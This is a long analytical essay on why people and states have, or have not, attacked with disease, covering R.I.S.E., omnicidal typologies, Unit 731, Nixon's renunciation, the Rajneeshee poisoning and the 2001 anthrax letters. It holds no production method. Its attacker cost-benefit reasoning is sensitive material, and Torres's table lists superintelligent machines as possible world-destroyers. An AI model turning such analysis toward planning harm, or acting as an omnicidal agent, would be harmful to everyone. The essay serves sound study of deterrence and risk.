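Accounts of how the plot ended differ slightly. The EU Non-Proliferation eLearning course *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* describes the members as teenagers with fantasies of "apocalyptic regeneration" and says police arrested them before they could attack. The accounts could both be right if the leaders fled after an arrest. Cuba imprisoned the leaders. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light sentence, while Schwandner appears to have died in Cuba.

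Koerner's explanation for the whole idea, drugs and sexual frustration, is more of a joke than a finding. Newspapers at the time treated the pair as incompetent fools, although the case study took the danger more seriously. Their competence matters less for understanding their motive. The two students had no prophet, little money and no enemy who had wronged them, yet within a few months they went from writing a manifesto to possessing biological agents. R.I.S.E. is the clearest known case of people who wanted to kill most of humanity with disease and took practical steps to do it.

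### People who want no survivors

A few people place no value on anyone's survival, including their own. Kallenborn and Ackerman find such views at the extreme edge of environmentalism. They quote the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humanity an "alien species" and a "cancer" that must be removed from the planet. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that if pressing a button would kill millions of people, "I would sacrifice myself without hesitating".

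People who say such things may not be willing to kill, since someone can sincerely believe that the Earth would be better off without people and still think it wrong to kill one. Linkola spent decades writing and speaking, and died in 2020 at 87 without having tried to kill anybody, as far as anyone knows. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to die out by having no more children, and Torres notes that it rejects violence and coercion.

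There is also a philosophical argument for destroying everyone. Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, not increasing happiness. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a strong version of this view would make a hero of a "benevolent world-exploder" who ended all suffering by painlessly destroying everyone who could suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no non-state actor had yet explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism as a platform.

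Even a committed negative utilitarian, who wants to minimize suffering, would have a strong reason not to attack with disease. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people ill, bereaved and hungry. Torres similarly observes that such a person would want a high probability of killing everyone and would avoid anything that merely made more people suffer. Since a partial catastrophe is far more likely than a total one, the theory comes close to forbidding the attempt. This reasoning restrains even someone who has no supporters and does not mind dying, but only if they think clearly about the likely result.

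In the nearest recent case, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it an intentional act of terrorism. Federal prosecutors later charged a second man with supplying him and said the two shared anti-natalist beliefs. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children, usually because every life contains suffering. Most are peaceful, and many would consider killing people a separate and much worse wrong.

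The bombing shows that somebody with these beliefs can be willing to kill and to die, but it is much weaker evidence of a wish to exterminate humanity. The bomber chose a place that represented what he opposed, as anti-abortion bombers have done, and there is no public sign that he was interested in disease. The FBI's category of "nihilistic violent extremists" should be interpreted with similar care, because many people who want society to collapse may hope to live to see it.

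Mass shooters who plan to die raise the same problem of interpretation. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 killed 13 people and then themselves. Torres notes that their bombs, had they worked, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. This is strong evidence that they wanted to kill many more people than they did, but it doesn't show whether their hatred would have extended to people in countries they had never thought about.

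### People who misjudge the danger

The risk of self-destruction restrains only attackers who recognise it. An attacker who wrongly believes that a disease will not spread beyond its target will be no more cautious than one who has chosen a non-contagious agent. Armies with their own scientists have made this kind of mistake. Japan's biological attacks in China, for example, also harmed Japanese troops.

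Torres describes two ways in which people who do not want to destroy the world might do so. A doomsday cult could have an accident while preparing for the day it has foretold. Or a government or group that wants limited harm could set off more than it intended. A numerical example in the Bulletin article shows how quickly small risks of error add up. Suppose that 500 people each have access to a device that could destroy civilisation, and each has a 1% chance of setting it off by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

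1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

No such device exists, and the 1% is arbitrary, but the calculation explains why Torres thinks error could be a greater threat than malice. One mistake is enough, and far more people might make one than want everybody dead.

A similar calculation applies to attackers who misjudge how far a disease would spread. Those who see the danger hold back and usually leave no record. Those who underestimate it go ahead. So the people who attack will tend to be those who got it wrong, even if most of the people who considered an attack got it right. Suppose that ten groups have the same values as the nationalist group in the worked example, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of making the mistake in the bottom row of the table. The chance that at least one of the ten makes it is about 65%:

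1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The risk of destroying themselves therefore helps explain why most groups hold back, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will. It may have become a slightly more reliable deterrent since 2020, because anyone who lived through the pandemic would find it harder to believe that a contagious disease stays in one place.

### Torres's types of omnicidal agent

Torres built a classification around the question of who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one. To want human extinction, a person would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of placing no value on surviving the catastrophe, and omnicidal, meaning they wanted everyone else to die. Most terrorists are neither. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, and human extinction would have made that impossible.

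*Agential Risks* sets out five types of agent that might deliberately cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The last column of the table shows how the self-destruction problem applies to each.

| Type | Examples in Torres | Does it need survivors? |
|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic actors | The Columbine killers | Often not |
| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, Ted Kaczynski | Only if the aim is to end civilisation, not humanity |
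| Religious terrorists | Aum Shinrikyo, the Islamic State | Usually, at least the believers |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Yes |
| Superintelligent machines | None so far | Not necessarily human ones |

Torres considers idiosyncratic actors especially worrying because this type probably has more potential members than any other. The Bulletin article adds negative utilitarians and suggests that they might become a danger only once very destructive weapons are widely available.

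Asking whether somebody would press the button is a good way to test what they want, but it is a poor guide to what they would do, because pressing a button takes a second and a real attack takes months or years. In that time people quarrel, lose interest, fall in love or talk to the police. Applying the test to people who have died also involves guesswork. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington in 2010 because he wanted people to stop having children, and police shot him dead. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Perhaps he would have, but he also demanded better television programmes about saving the planet, which suggests he still had some hope of persuading people.

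Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, is another awkward fit. He wrote that his revolution was against the "economic and technological basis of the present society", and might or might not involve violence. He killed people, but human extinction would have defeated his purpose of returning humanity to a simpler way of life.

A later version of the framework partly addresses this difficulty by separating what agents want from why they want it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists four possible goals: to kill a large part of the human population, to destroy civilisation, to start a global or apocalyptic war, or to cause human extinction. People with different motives can share a goal. For example, an environmentalist and a religious believer might both want most of humanity dead. Two environmentalists might also disagree about whether anyone should be left.

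Of these four goals, only extinction requires everyone to die. R.I.S.E. wanted to kill a large part of humanity, Kaczynski wanted to end industrial civilisation, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think that Aum hoped to bring on an apocalyptic war. All of them wanted some people to survive. In principle, then, most of the people Torres classes as potential world-destroyers should fear going too far. If they made a mistake, it was in judging the risk to themselves, which still mattered to them.

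### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks this attention to fanatics is misplaced. In a BBC article, which the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarises on its website, Kemp looked at who was creating the means of global destruction. Kemp found that the threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technology all came from "secretive, unchecked, power."

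Kemp calls those responsible "agents of doom". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp describes them as "large, psychopathic corporations and groups which produce global catastrophic risk" and names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. On this view, the threats come from a very small number of rich and powerful organisations, not from human nature or humanity as a whole.

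An organisation such as an oil company or a nuclear force can risk a catastrophe without anyone in it wanting one or holding apocalyptic beliefs. The company's directors and the force's generals would lose by the collapse of civilisation. The risk of destroying themselves fails to restrain them because each organisation gains the whole benefit of what it does but bears only a small share of the risk, and it may expect a competitor to go ahead if it holds back. This is a familiar problem in economics.

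Kemp and Torres are partly answering different questions. Torres began by asking who would destroy the world if they could. According to the 2023 paper, Kemp asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. Torres now thinks the two approaches should be combined. Kemp's emphasis seems right for climate change and nuclear war, because no cult can heat the planet or build thousands of warheads.

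Governments have run by far the largest biological weapons programmes, and the one non-state group with serious resources failed, which supports Kemp's view. But a pathogen can multiply without a factory, so the harm an organisation can do with disease depends less on its size than it does with carbon dioxide or missiles. The two views also overlap when a person with destructive wishes already works inside a powerful institution. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, he acted from private motives and used anthrax from the government laboratory where he worked.

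### How many such people are there?

Nobody has a reliable count of people who want to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman reason that among the world's roughly eight billion people, many of them mentally ill, traumatised or extremely self-absorbed, "at least a handful" will almost certainly come to see doing so as a solution to their own troubles.

This is a reasonable argument that the number is not zero, but it doesn't show how large the number is. Eight people in the world would have such a wish if the rate were one in a billion, and 8,000 if it were one in a million. No survey could distinguish these rates, because even a poll of a million people would probably include one such person or none, and many more would say yes because they were joking, angry or had misread the question.

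The historical record gives firmer evidence that some people have wanted to inflict mass casualties with biological agents. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a survey of cases from 1900 to 2000, found abundant evidence of this intent and concluded that these people lacked the ability to carry out their plans. Carus distinguishes ordinary terrorists, who use violence as a means, from groups whose goal is mass killing. He writes that such groups "are not common, yet they do exist."

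However, the evidence for individual cases is often poor. Carus could substantiate only 27 of 54 alleged terrorist cases. Two of the seven well-known plots that Tucker compares are doubtful. One, attributed to the Weather Underground in 1970, was probably apocryphal, and the German government later repudiated the other, attributed to the Red Army Faction in 1980. Of the other five, only the plots by R.I.S.E. and Aum clearly aimed at mass death. The European course, which discusses six incidents, also names only these two groups as examples of attackers who wanted mass casualties.

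People write far more manifestos than they act on, so counting manifestos would greatly exaggerate the danger. A count of attacks would understate it, because abandoned plots often leave no trace. R.I.S.E. might have left none if nobody had discovered what its members were doing.

Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that a lone individual would have great difficulty causing a global catastrophe, so in practice several people would have to work together. Nearly all of them would need to share the motive. People join violent groups for friendship, family loyalty or excitement, but those reasons are seldom enough to make someone help end the world. If one person in a million wanted to end the world, a city region of eight million would contain about eight such people, half as many as Schwandner hoped to recruit. They would also have to find one another without alarming anybody else.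 The internet makes this easier than it was in 1971, but it also makes it easier for the police to find them.

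## Why have states with biological weapons seldom used them?

R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo lacked the means for a mass-scale biological attack, but governments have had laboratories, experts, decades to work and enemies they badly wanted to defeat. If a government has a working weapon and doesn't use it, lack of ability can't be the main reason, so states are a better test of motive than cults are.

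The evidence comes from few states, however. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. As far as anyone knows, only the United States and the Soviet Union developed the means for large-scale attacks. Lack of capability probably explains much of why most of the others seldom used biological weapons.

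Cross and Carus consider Japan's attacks on China the only large-scale use. Carus (2015) warns in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some other supposed attacks never happened or rest on poor evidence. In 1952, for example, China and North Korea accused the United States of biological warfare in Korea. Documents from Russian archives suggest that Soviet, Chinese and North Korean officials invented the charge, though Grunden and Tuovinen (2025) report in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* that historians still argue about it.

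### Japan's attacks and their cost to Japan

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it encouraged Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded Japan's biological weapons programme. Ishii reasoned that diplomats would not have outlawed biological weapons unless the weapons had great potential, and he persuaded his superiors that Japan must not fall behind. Japan had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970.

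Ishii's organisation, best known as Unit 731 after its main unit, first attacked Soviet troops with biological weapons during a border conflict in 1939. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, thinks that few Soviet soldiers fell ill, and that Ishii's group expected this but wanted to test the weapons in combat. At least one Japanese soldier caught the disease used in the attack and died.

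In October 1940 Japan attacked the Chinese city of Ningbo, where 106 people died. Tsuneishi considers it the deadliest in a series of attacks on cities, but a military failure given the risk to the bombers. A few months later, Ishii admitted to a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought".

The worst reported harm to Japan's own side came in 1942, when its troops entered an area of Zhejiang province that Japan had just attacked. More than 10,000 became casualties and over 1,700 died. These figures are uncertain because they come from the recollection of one Japanese medic, whom the Americans captured in 1944. He had seen the statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing and believed the true number of deaths was considerably higher. Tsuneishi also finds that the army's general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after 1942.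 Even so, the army did not give them up and asked for a method that would be safer for its own troops.

Biological attacks that failed militarily could still be disastrous for civilians. Grunden and Tuovinen put the casualties of Japan's biological warfare across Asia at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them civilians.

### The American programme and Nixon's decision

Britain and the United States began their programmes partly out of fear of Germany. British officials set up a committee in 1936 after intelligence reports of German work, and the United States started a formal programme in 1943. But the German effort was small, and Hitler opposed offensive use. Cross and Carus argue that poor intelligence about Germany served mainly to justify an American programme that leading scientific advisers already wanted.

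After the Second World War, American policy allowed the use of biological weapons only in retaliation. In 1956 the government began to allow their use in a general war if the president approved. The United States is not known to have used them under either policy.

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". One of his stated reasons was that such weapons were unpredictable. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the offensive programme had finally succeeded after 25 years of effort, so Nixon was not abandoning a failed project. He extended the renunciation to toxins the following February, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years while continuing defensive research.

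Nixon also had political reasons. Grunden and Tuovinen describe growing pressure at home and abroad over the American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons was a relatively small concession for a country with a huge nuclear arsenal, and the army kept its tear gas.

### A treaty without inspectors

The American decision helped clear the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, none of which the Geneva Protocol had covered. By August 2025 it had 189 member states. But it has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Chemical weapons have had a treaty with compulsory inspections since the 1990s. Inspection is harder for biological weapons because much of the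 research and equipment used to make them is also used in medicine.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its programme. In April 1974 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ordered the creation of a network of research and production sites disguised as medicine makers. As many as 60,000 people may have worked in the Soviet programmes. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated animal feed, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

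It remains unclear what Soviet leaders wanted their biological weapons for. Cross and Carus report that information about Soviet plans is so sparse that historians question whether the armed forces ever had a doctrine for using the weapons in battle.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Before the Gulf War began in January 1991, the United States and Britain vaccinated troops against anthrax in case Saddam Hussein used it on the coalition preparing to drive him out of Kuwait. He used neither chemical nor biological weapons in that war. In 1995, under pressure from United Nations inspectors, Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme dating back to 1974.

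The usual explanation is that Saddam feared retaliation. President George H. W. Bush had warned him in a letter that America would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and would demand the strongest possible response. Iraqi troops set fire to the oil wells anyway, but Saddam may have expected a much harsher punishment for a biological attack. He may also have doubted that his weapons would work against vaccinated troops. And because the coalition stopped short of Baghdad, he always had something left to lose.

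### Testing five explanations

Analysts offer five main reasons for restraint: fear of retaliation, low military value, uncontrolled spread, law and morality, and better alternatives. A rough inequality helps keep them apart. A government has reason to attack first with disease only if:

*B* − (*q* × *R*) − (*s* × *L*) − *N* > *A*

Here *B* is the military benefit, *q* is the chance that the enemy retaliates, and *R* is the harm from that retaliation. *s* is the chance that the disease reaches the attacker's own side, and *L* is the resulting loss. *N* is the political and moral damage from breaking a widely accepted rule, and *A* is what the government could gain with its best other weapon. Nobody can measure these terms, but the historical cases give some idea of which ones mattered.

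Retaliation is the easiest to check, because the cases differ in whether the victim could respond.

| Conflict | Could the target respond with biological weapons? | Biological attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan against the Soviet Union, 1939 | Possibly | Yes, with little effect |
| Japan against China, from 1940 | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Britain was preparing to | None on a mass scale |
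| United States in Vietnam, until 1969 | No known ability | None known |
| Rhodesia against guerrillas, late 1970s | No | Reported |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | No known ability | None known, but many chemical attacks |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | No, but it had nuclear weapons | None |

Grunden and Tuovinen conclude that in war, the ability to retaliate mattered more than the law. Japan's attacks on China and Rhodesia's reported use of biological weapons against guerrillas fit this conclusion well. Cross and Carus treat the Rhodesian attacks as fact, while *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) calls them alleged. Germany's restraint also fits, though the 2026 editorial *Chemical and biological weapons* says only that fear of retaliation "perhaps" prevented mass use in the Second World War.

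Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Japan used biological weapons against the Soviet Union, which had its own programme, while the United States is not known to have used them in Vietnam, where its enemy had no obvious way to respond in kind. Iraq's apparent decision not to use them in its war with Iran doesn't fit very well either, unless its biological weapons were not ready in time.

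Cross and Carus think states have seldom used biological weapons mainly because the weapons have little military value. If they had been useful, they argue, states would have used them more often. This argument risks being circular, since states would also have held back from using effective weapons if they feared retaliation or disgrace. Better evidence is that people who tried the weapons, such as Ishii and the Japanese general staff, were disappointed by the results. The main difficulty for this view is the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, so the government must have expected some benefit or had other reasons to keep funding it.

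For states, the risk of self-destruction comes from uncontrolled spread, which explains the Japanese losses in Zhejiang and part of Nixon's case against biological weapons. This risk probably matters more to a government than to a small sect, because a government has a whole population to protect. It does less to explain why states have seldom used non-contagious agents such as anthrax, an early focus of British work, and Japan continued its attacks despite the danger to its own troops. However, Cross and Carus expect that, after COVID-19, the risk of uncontrolled spread will discourage governments from deliberately releasing a contagious agent on a large scale.

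The strongest disagreement is over how much morality and law matter. An article in War on the Rocks argues that military explanations overlook the power of a taboo against biological weapons. Cross and Carus reply that governments willingly renounce weapons they consider nearly useless, and that the norms have arguably weakened in recent years without any increase in programmes. But they also say that governments hide their programmes because exposure would harm them politically. If so, the norm has some influence even on governments that break it.

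The cases suggest that law alone restrains few governments determined to break it. Ishii took encouragement from the Geneva Protocol, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop Brezhnev. After the Second World War, the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their research data. American restraint in Vietnam is better evidence of a norm against using biological weapons, but their low military value would explain it equally well.

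The explanation that states had better alternatives applies most clearly to the Western countries that gave up their programmes. France, Britain and the United States chose to rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. According to another article in War on the Rocks, advanced conventional weapons now also leave little reason to use biological weapons in a large offensive. The Soviet Union is again the exception, since it enlarged its biological programme when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Cross and Carus also find little support for the idea that poorer states choose biological weapons as a substitute for a nuclear bomb.

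No single reason explains every case. Low military value and the availability of better alternatives together explain the most cases, and a low risk of retaliation helps to explain why Japan used biological weapons far more freely against China than most states have against anyone.

### Why build a weapon without planning to use it?

A government can build biological weapons and hope never to use them. Most governments that had them renounced first use and kept them to deter an enemy, according to the War on the Rocks article on military value, so they would consider years without an attack a success. A state programme is therefore much weaker evidence of a wish to attack than a cult's laboratory would be.

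As with the deterrent that bin Laden claimed to have, though, the enemy has to believe in it. Suppose a government would gain 30 points by attacking first and lose 100 if its victim retaliated, and ignore the other costs. It will attack if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 30%:

30 / 100 = 0.3

A hidden arsenal is of little use as a deterrent. To take an invented figure, an attacker that thinks the chance of retaliation is 5% will go ahead, even if the victim secretly has enough weapons to make retaliation certain.

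Cross and Carus know of only two countries, the United States and Egypt, that disclosed a biological capability while their programmes were active. Since 1975, any member of the convention that announced an arsenal would be admitting a breach. Even a secret programme could cause fear, however. During the Second World War the Allies greatly overestimated Germany's programme, though Germany barely had any biological weapons, and they had little idea that Japan's programme was the largest in the world. Germany may therefore have deterred them more than Japan did.

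There is less agreement about prestige. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, lists it among the goals that might lead a state to want biological weapons, in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Cross and Carus find this untenable, because a country can't gain international standing from something it hides. Secrecy doesn't rule out standing within a government, though, and people can have good personal reasons to keep a programme going when nobody has a plan for war. Cross and Carus describe scientists in several countries who campaigned for programmes with only vague ideas of how an army might use the results. Soviet staff lived better than colleagues in other fields, although they could not travel abroad.

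Secrecy also suits some uses of biological weapons, since a government can more easily deny a killing if the weapon is hard to trace. Most programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassinating opponents of the regime, often with toxins. Cross and Carus consider assassination, sabotage and economic damage much more likely uses today than a mass-scale attack. Some small attacks may never have come to light, so states have probably used biological weapons more often than is publicly known.

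### What governments now suspect of each other

According to Cross and Carus, the US State Department's annual arms control report (2025) states that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes, that Iran still intends to do offensive research, and that some Chinese activities raise doubts about compliance. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the report also described Chinese military research, partly aided by AI, with possible weapons uses.

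These are official allegations, and they differ in strength. "Has a programme" is a much more serious charge than "raises concerns". None is as well established as the old Soviet programme, which a Russian president admitted and former participants described. American intelligence has made large mistakes in both directions. It underestimated the Soviet effort late in the Cold War, while the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up none of the unconventional weapons the American government had said were there.

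Even if all four allegations were true, that would be well below the peak of ten programmes in the late 1970s. But Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks now get more attention than what states are doing, including what they see as the Chinese military's fundamental rethinking of biological warfare.

The dispute over laboratories in Ukraine shows how funding for ordinary research can lead to accusations of weapons work. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. The state outlet Vesti reported that the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken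 the Biological Weapons Convention. Funding a laboratory that studies dangerous diseases is not evidence of a weapon. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, rejected the weapons claim, and the Lithuanian fact-check 15min's *JAV finansuoja laboratorijas Ukrainoje, tačiau „biologinio ginklo“ teorijoms įrodymų nėra* found no evidence for it.

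Paxton worries that a state may act on such beliefs whether or not they are true. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If the United States tries to stay ahead in AI and keep China out, Chinese leaders may come to suspect American intentions in biology too. They might then start work they consider defensive, which American officials would see as a threat. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer frightens the other.

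Cross and Carus doubt that this will produce an arms race. Governments can't easily match an arsenal they can't see or measure, and having biological weapons is a poor defence against another country's. They also point out that for a decade Russia has accused the United States and others of running weapons programmes, apparently without causing any country to start one.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence services can hardly detect a small covert programme. They can be fairly confident that no large, visible race has begun, but much less confident that no government has secretly set up a laboratory because of a rumour. Britain's programme is a reason to take Paxton's concern seriously. It began with reports about Germany in 1936, and within a few years Britain was preparing biological weapons in response to an enemy programme that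 hardly existed.

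## What changes when an attacker stands to gain?

Governments that built biological weapons usually hoped for some advantage, such as deterring an enemy. Private attackers may also hope to gain something, such as money, power, a better career or the satisfaction of hurting someone they hate. These motives are far more common than a wish to destroy the world, so they could give many more people a reason to use disease. But an attacker who hopes to gain also has to care about what happens afterwards, and that affects how large an attack is worth making. The two best-known biological attacks in the United States, in 1984 and 2001, both seem to have been carried out for gain, although the motive for the second is still disputed.

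### An election in Oregon

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, to build a new international headquarters. They turned part of it into a city, Rajneeshpuram. Their neighbours disliked their values and their building plans, and a court challenge to the city's charter held up new construction. According to a 1997 medical study by Török, Tauxe and colleagues, *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, the commune's members believed that the election of county commissioners on 6 November 1984 would significantly affect what they could build.

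Members later told investigators that they had planned to make the people of The Dalles, the county seat, too ill to vote. They poisoned restaurant food that September to test the plan. People fell ill in two waves, the second much larger, and informants said the attackers had been frustrated when their early attempts did not cause widespread illness. The 751 known patients, aged from newborn to 87, were equal to about 7% of the town's 10,500 people, although some were visitors. At least 45 went to hospital, and nobody died.

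The plan did not call for any deaths. Tucker describes the aim as political control of the county, which would have been worth little to the commune if its members had gone to prison or the county had stopped functioning. The attackers still may not have cared much about the victims, since food poisoning can kill babies and old people and they could not be sure that it wouldn't.

Health officials considered deliberate poisoning early on and rejected it. They saw no motive because the outbreak came weeks before the election, and they did not consider that it might be a trial run. Nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand, which they assumed terrorists or extortionists would have done. But the cult wanted votes, and publicity would have ruined the plan. Carus finds that virtually all the bioterrorists in his survey tried to keep their use of a biological agent secret. Unlike the terrorists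 Jenkins describes, who wanted a lot of people watching, these attackers did not need an audience.

The group never carried out the election-day attack. The commune collapsed in 1985, and investigators needed more than a year after the outbreak to gather enough evidence to link it to the commune. In 1986 two members pleaded guilty and received four-and-a-half-year prison sentences, to run alongside other sentences. The group gained nothing from the attack, although it caused the largest outbreak of foodborne disease reported to the federal health authorities in 1984.

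Carus thinks the circumstances are unlikely to recur, and they were odd, with a religious commune fighting over land use in a county of only 21,000 people. But the motive was quite ordinary, since many people have cheated in local elections.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax to two US senators and several news organisations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that at least 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The dead were a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, none of whom was named on the envelopes that investigators recovered. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics because they might have been exposed, and the Washington mail centre where the two postal workers worked stayed shut for more than two years.

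The letters are poor evidence of how many people the sender wanted to kill. Those sent in September told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests a wish to frighten, but those sent in October said "you die now". Both sets carried Islamist slogans, and at first investigators did not know whether a government, a terrorist organisation or one person had sent them. They also searched company records for any business that might have carried out the attacks for financial gain. They examined more than 1,000 suspects and eventually ruled out nearly all of them, including Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher who had come under public suspicion in 2002.

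In February 2010, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* reported the official finding that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

The Department proposes a mainly professional motive. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. By the summer of 2001, the existing vaccine was failing to meet its required strength, critics were blaming it for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and his managers were thinking of moving him to work on a different disease. He took criticism badly, and he also felt abandoned by two former colleagues he had relied on emotionally. Within months of the letters, regulators had approved the vaccine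 and his career had recovered. He also received an award for his anthrax work, though the Department admits that he could hardly have expected that.

A panel of experts who reviewed his psychiatric records under a court order emphasized other motives, concluding that he wanted revenge and personal and career validation (The Washington Times, 2011). The Department does not list money among his motives.

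If the official account is right, Ivins stood to gain from public alarm about anthrax and not from the deaths. A few letters were enough to cause the alarm, and he could benefit from it only if he stayed alive, free and employed.

### How strong is the case?

The motive is the weakest part of the official account. The Washington Times (2008) wrote just after Ivins's death that his motive would never be known for sure. The Department inferred it from his emails, his interviews and the timing. The recovery of the vaccine programme shows that he benefited from the attacks, but not that he planned to. Other anthrax researchers benefited too, and many scientists have had failing projects and harsh critics without carrying out an attack.

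Some people doubt that Ivins sent the anthrax letters. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* quotes two of them. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, said there was "absolutely no evidence he did anything", as a defence lawyer would be expected to say. Rush Holt, who represented the part of New Jersey where the sender posted the letters, had no client to protect, and he did not think the evidence would stand up in court.

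The best-known challenge concerns the science. Genetic tests had led the FBI to a single flask of anthrax in Ivins's keeping. In February 2011 a National Research Council committee agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the strain in the letters. But it found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The Department of Justice replied that the committee had not reviewed the ordinary detective work, and that the investigation as a whole had decided the case. These positions are compatible, since the committee did not find Ivins innocent and the Department did not claim that the laboratory results were enough on their own.

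Later that year ProPublica, the PBS programme *Frontline* and McClatchy Newspapers re-examined the case together. They found documents and accounts from former colleagues that conflicted with some of the evidence, but they did not clear Ivins and left much of the case unchallenged. PBS also reported that searches of his home and car in 2007 found no anthrax spores, and that the FBI never proved he posted the letters. *The FBI Responds To “The Anthrax Files”* (Wiser and Detzel, 2011) reports that a senior FBI official disputed the journalists' findings in a letter to the New York Times.

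Doubts about the culprit and doubts about the motive add up. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that Ivins sent the letters and 60% sure that, if he did, he mainly wanted to save his work. That reader should be only 48% sure that the letters were an attack for professional gain:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The case therefore illustrates how someone might gain from a small biological attack, but it is weak evidence for any general claim about scientists or their careers.

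### What private poisoners want

The less famous cases are more informative because there are more of them. Carus confirmed 180 cases between 1900 and 2000 in which terrorists, criminals or unidentified people used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He classed 27 as terrorist and 56 as criminal, and could not classify the other 97, most of which were anthrax hoaxes. The table lists the main objectives he found, omitting a few small categories.

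| Objective | Terrorist cases | Criminal cases | Unclassified cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder of particular people | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Extortion | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Frightening people | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| Disruption | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Revenge | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mass murder | 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 9 | 7 | 72 |

(Carus's own figures for mass murder disagree by one.)

Revenge probably looks rare here only because of how Carus sorted the cases. He counted murder separately from revenge and money, but many of the 17 murder cases may have been motivated by one or the other. Officials who saw the cases as they came in gave revenge a larger part. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told the Senate in 1997 that criminal interest in biological agents frequently came from jealousy or personal conflict. In testimony that Tucker quotes in *Toxic Terror*, Robert Blitzer, who had been the FBI's chief of domestic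 terrorism, described one of the two main types of American offender as loners who were mentally unstable, wanted revenge for a personal grievance or were pursuing a vendetta.

One of Carus's revenge cases shows how hard it can be to name a single motive. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese doctor, was angry about how his superiors treated him during his medical training, and infected at least 66 patients and colleagues before his arrest in 1966. Some people suspected that he was also creating cases of disease to study for his own research, which would mean he wanted academic success as well as revenge.

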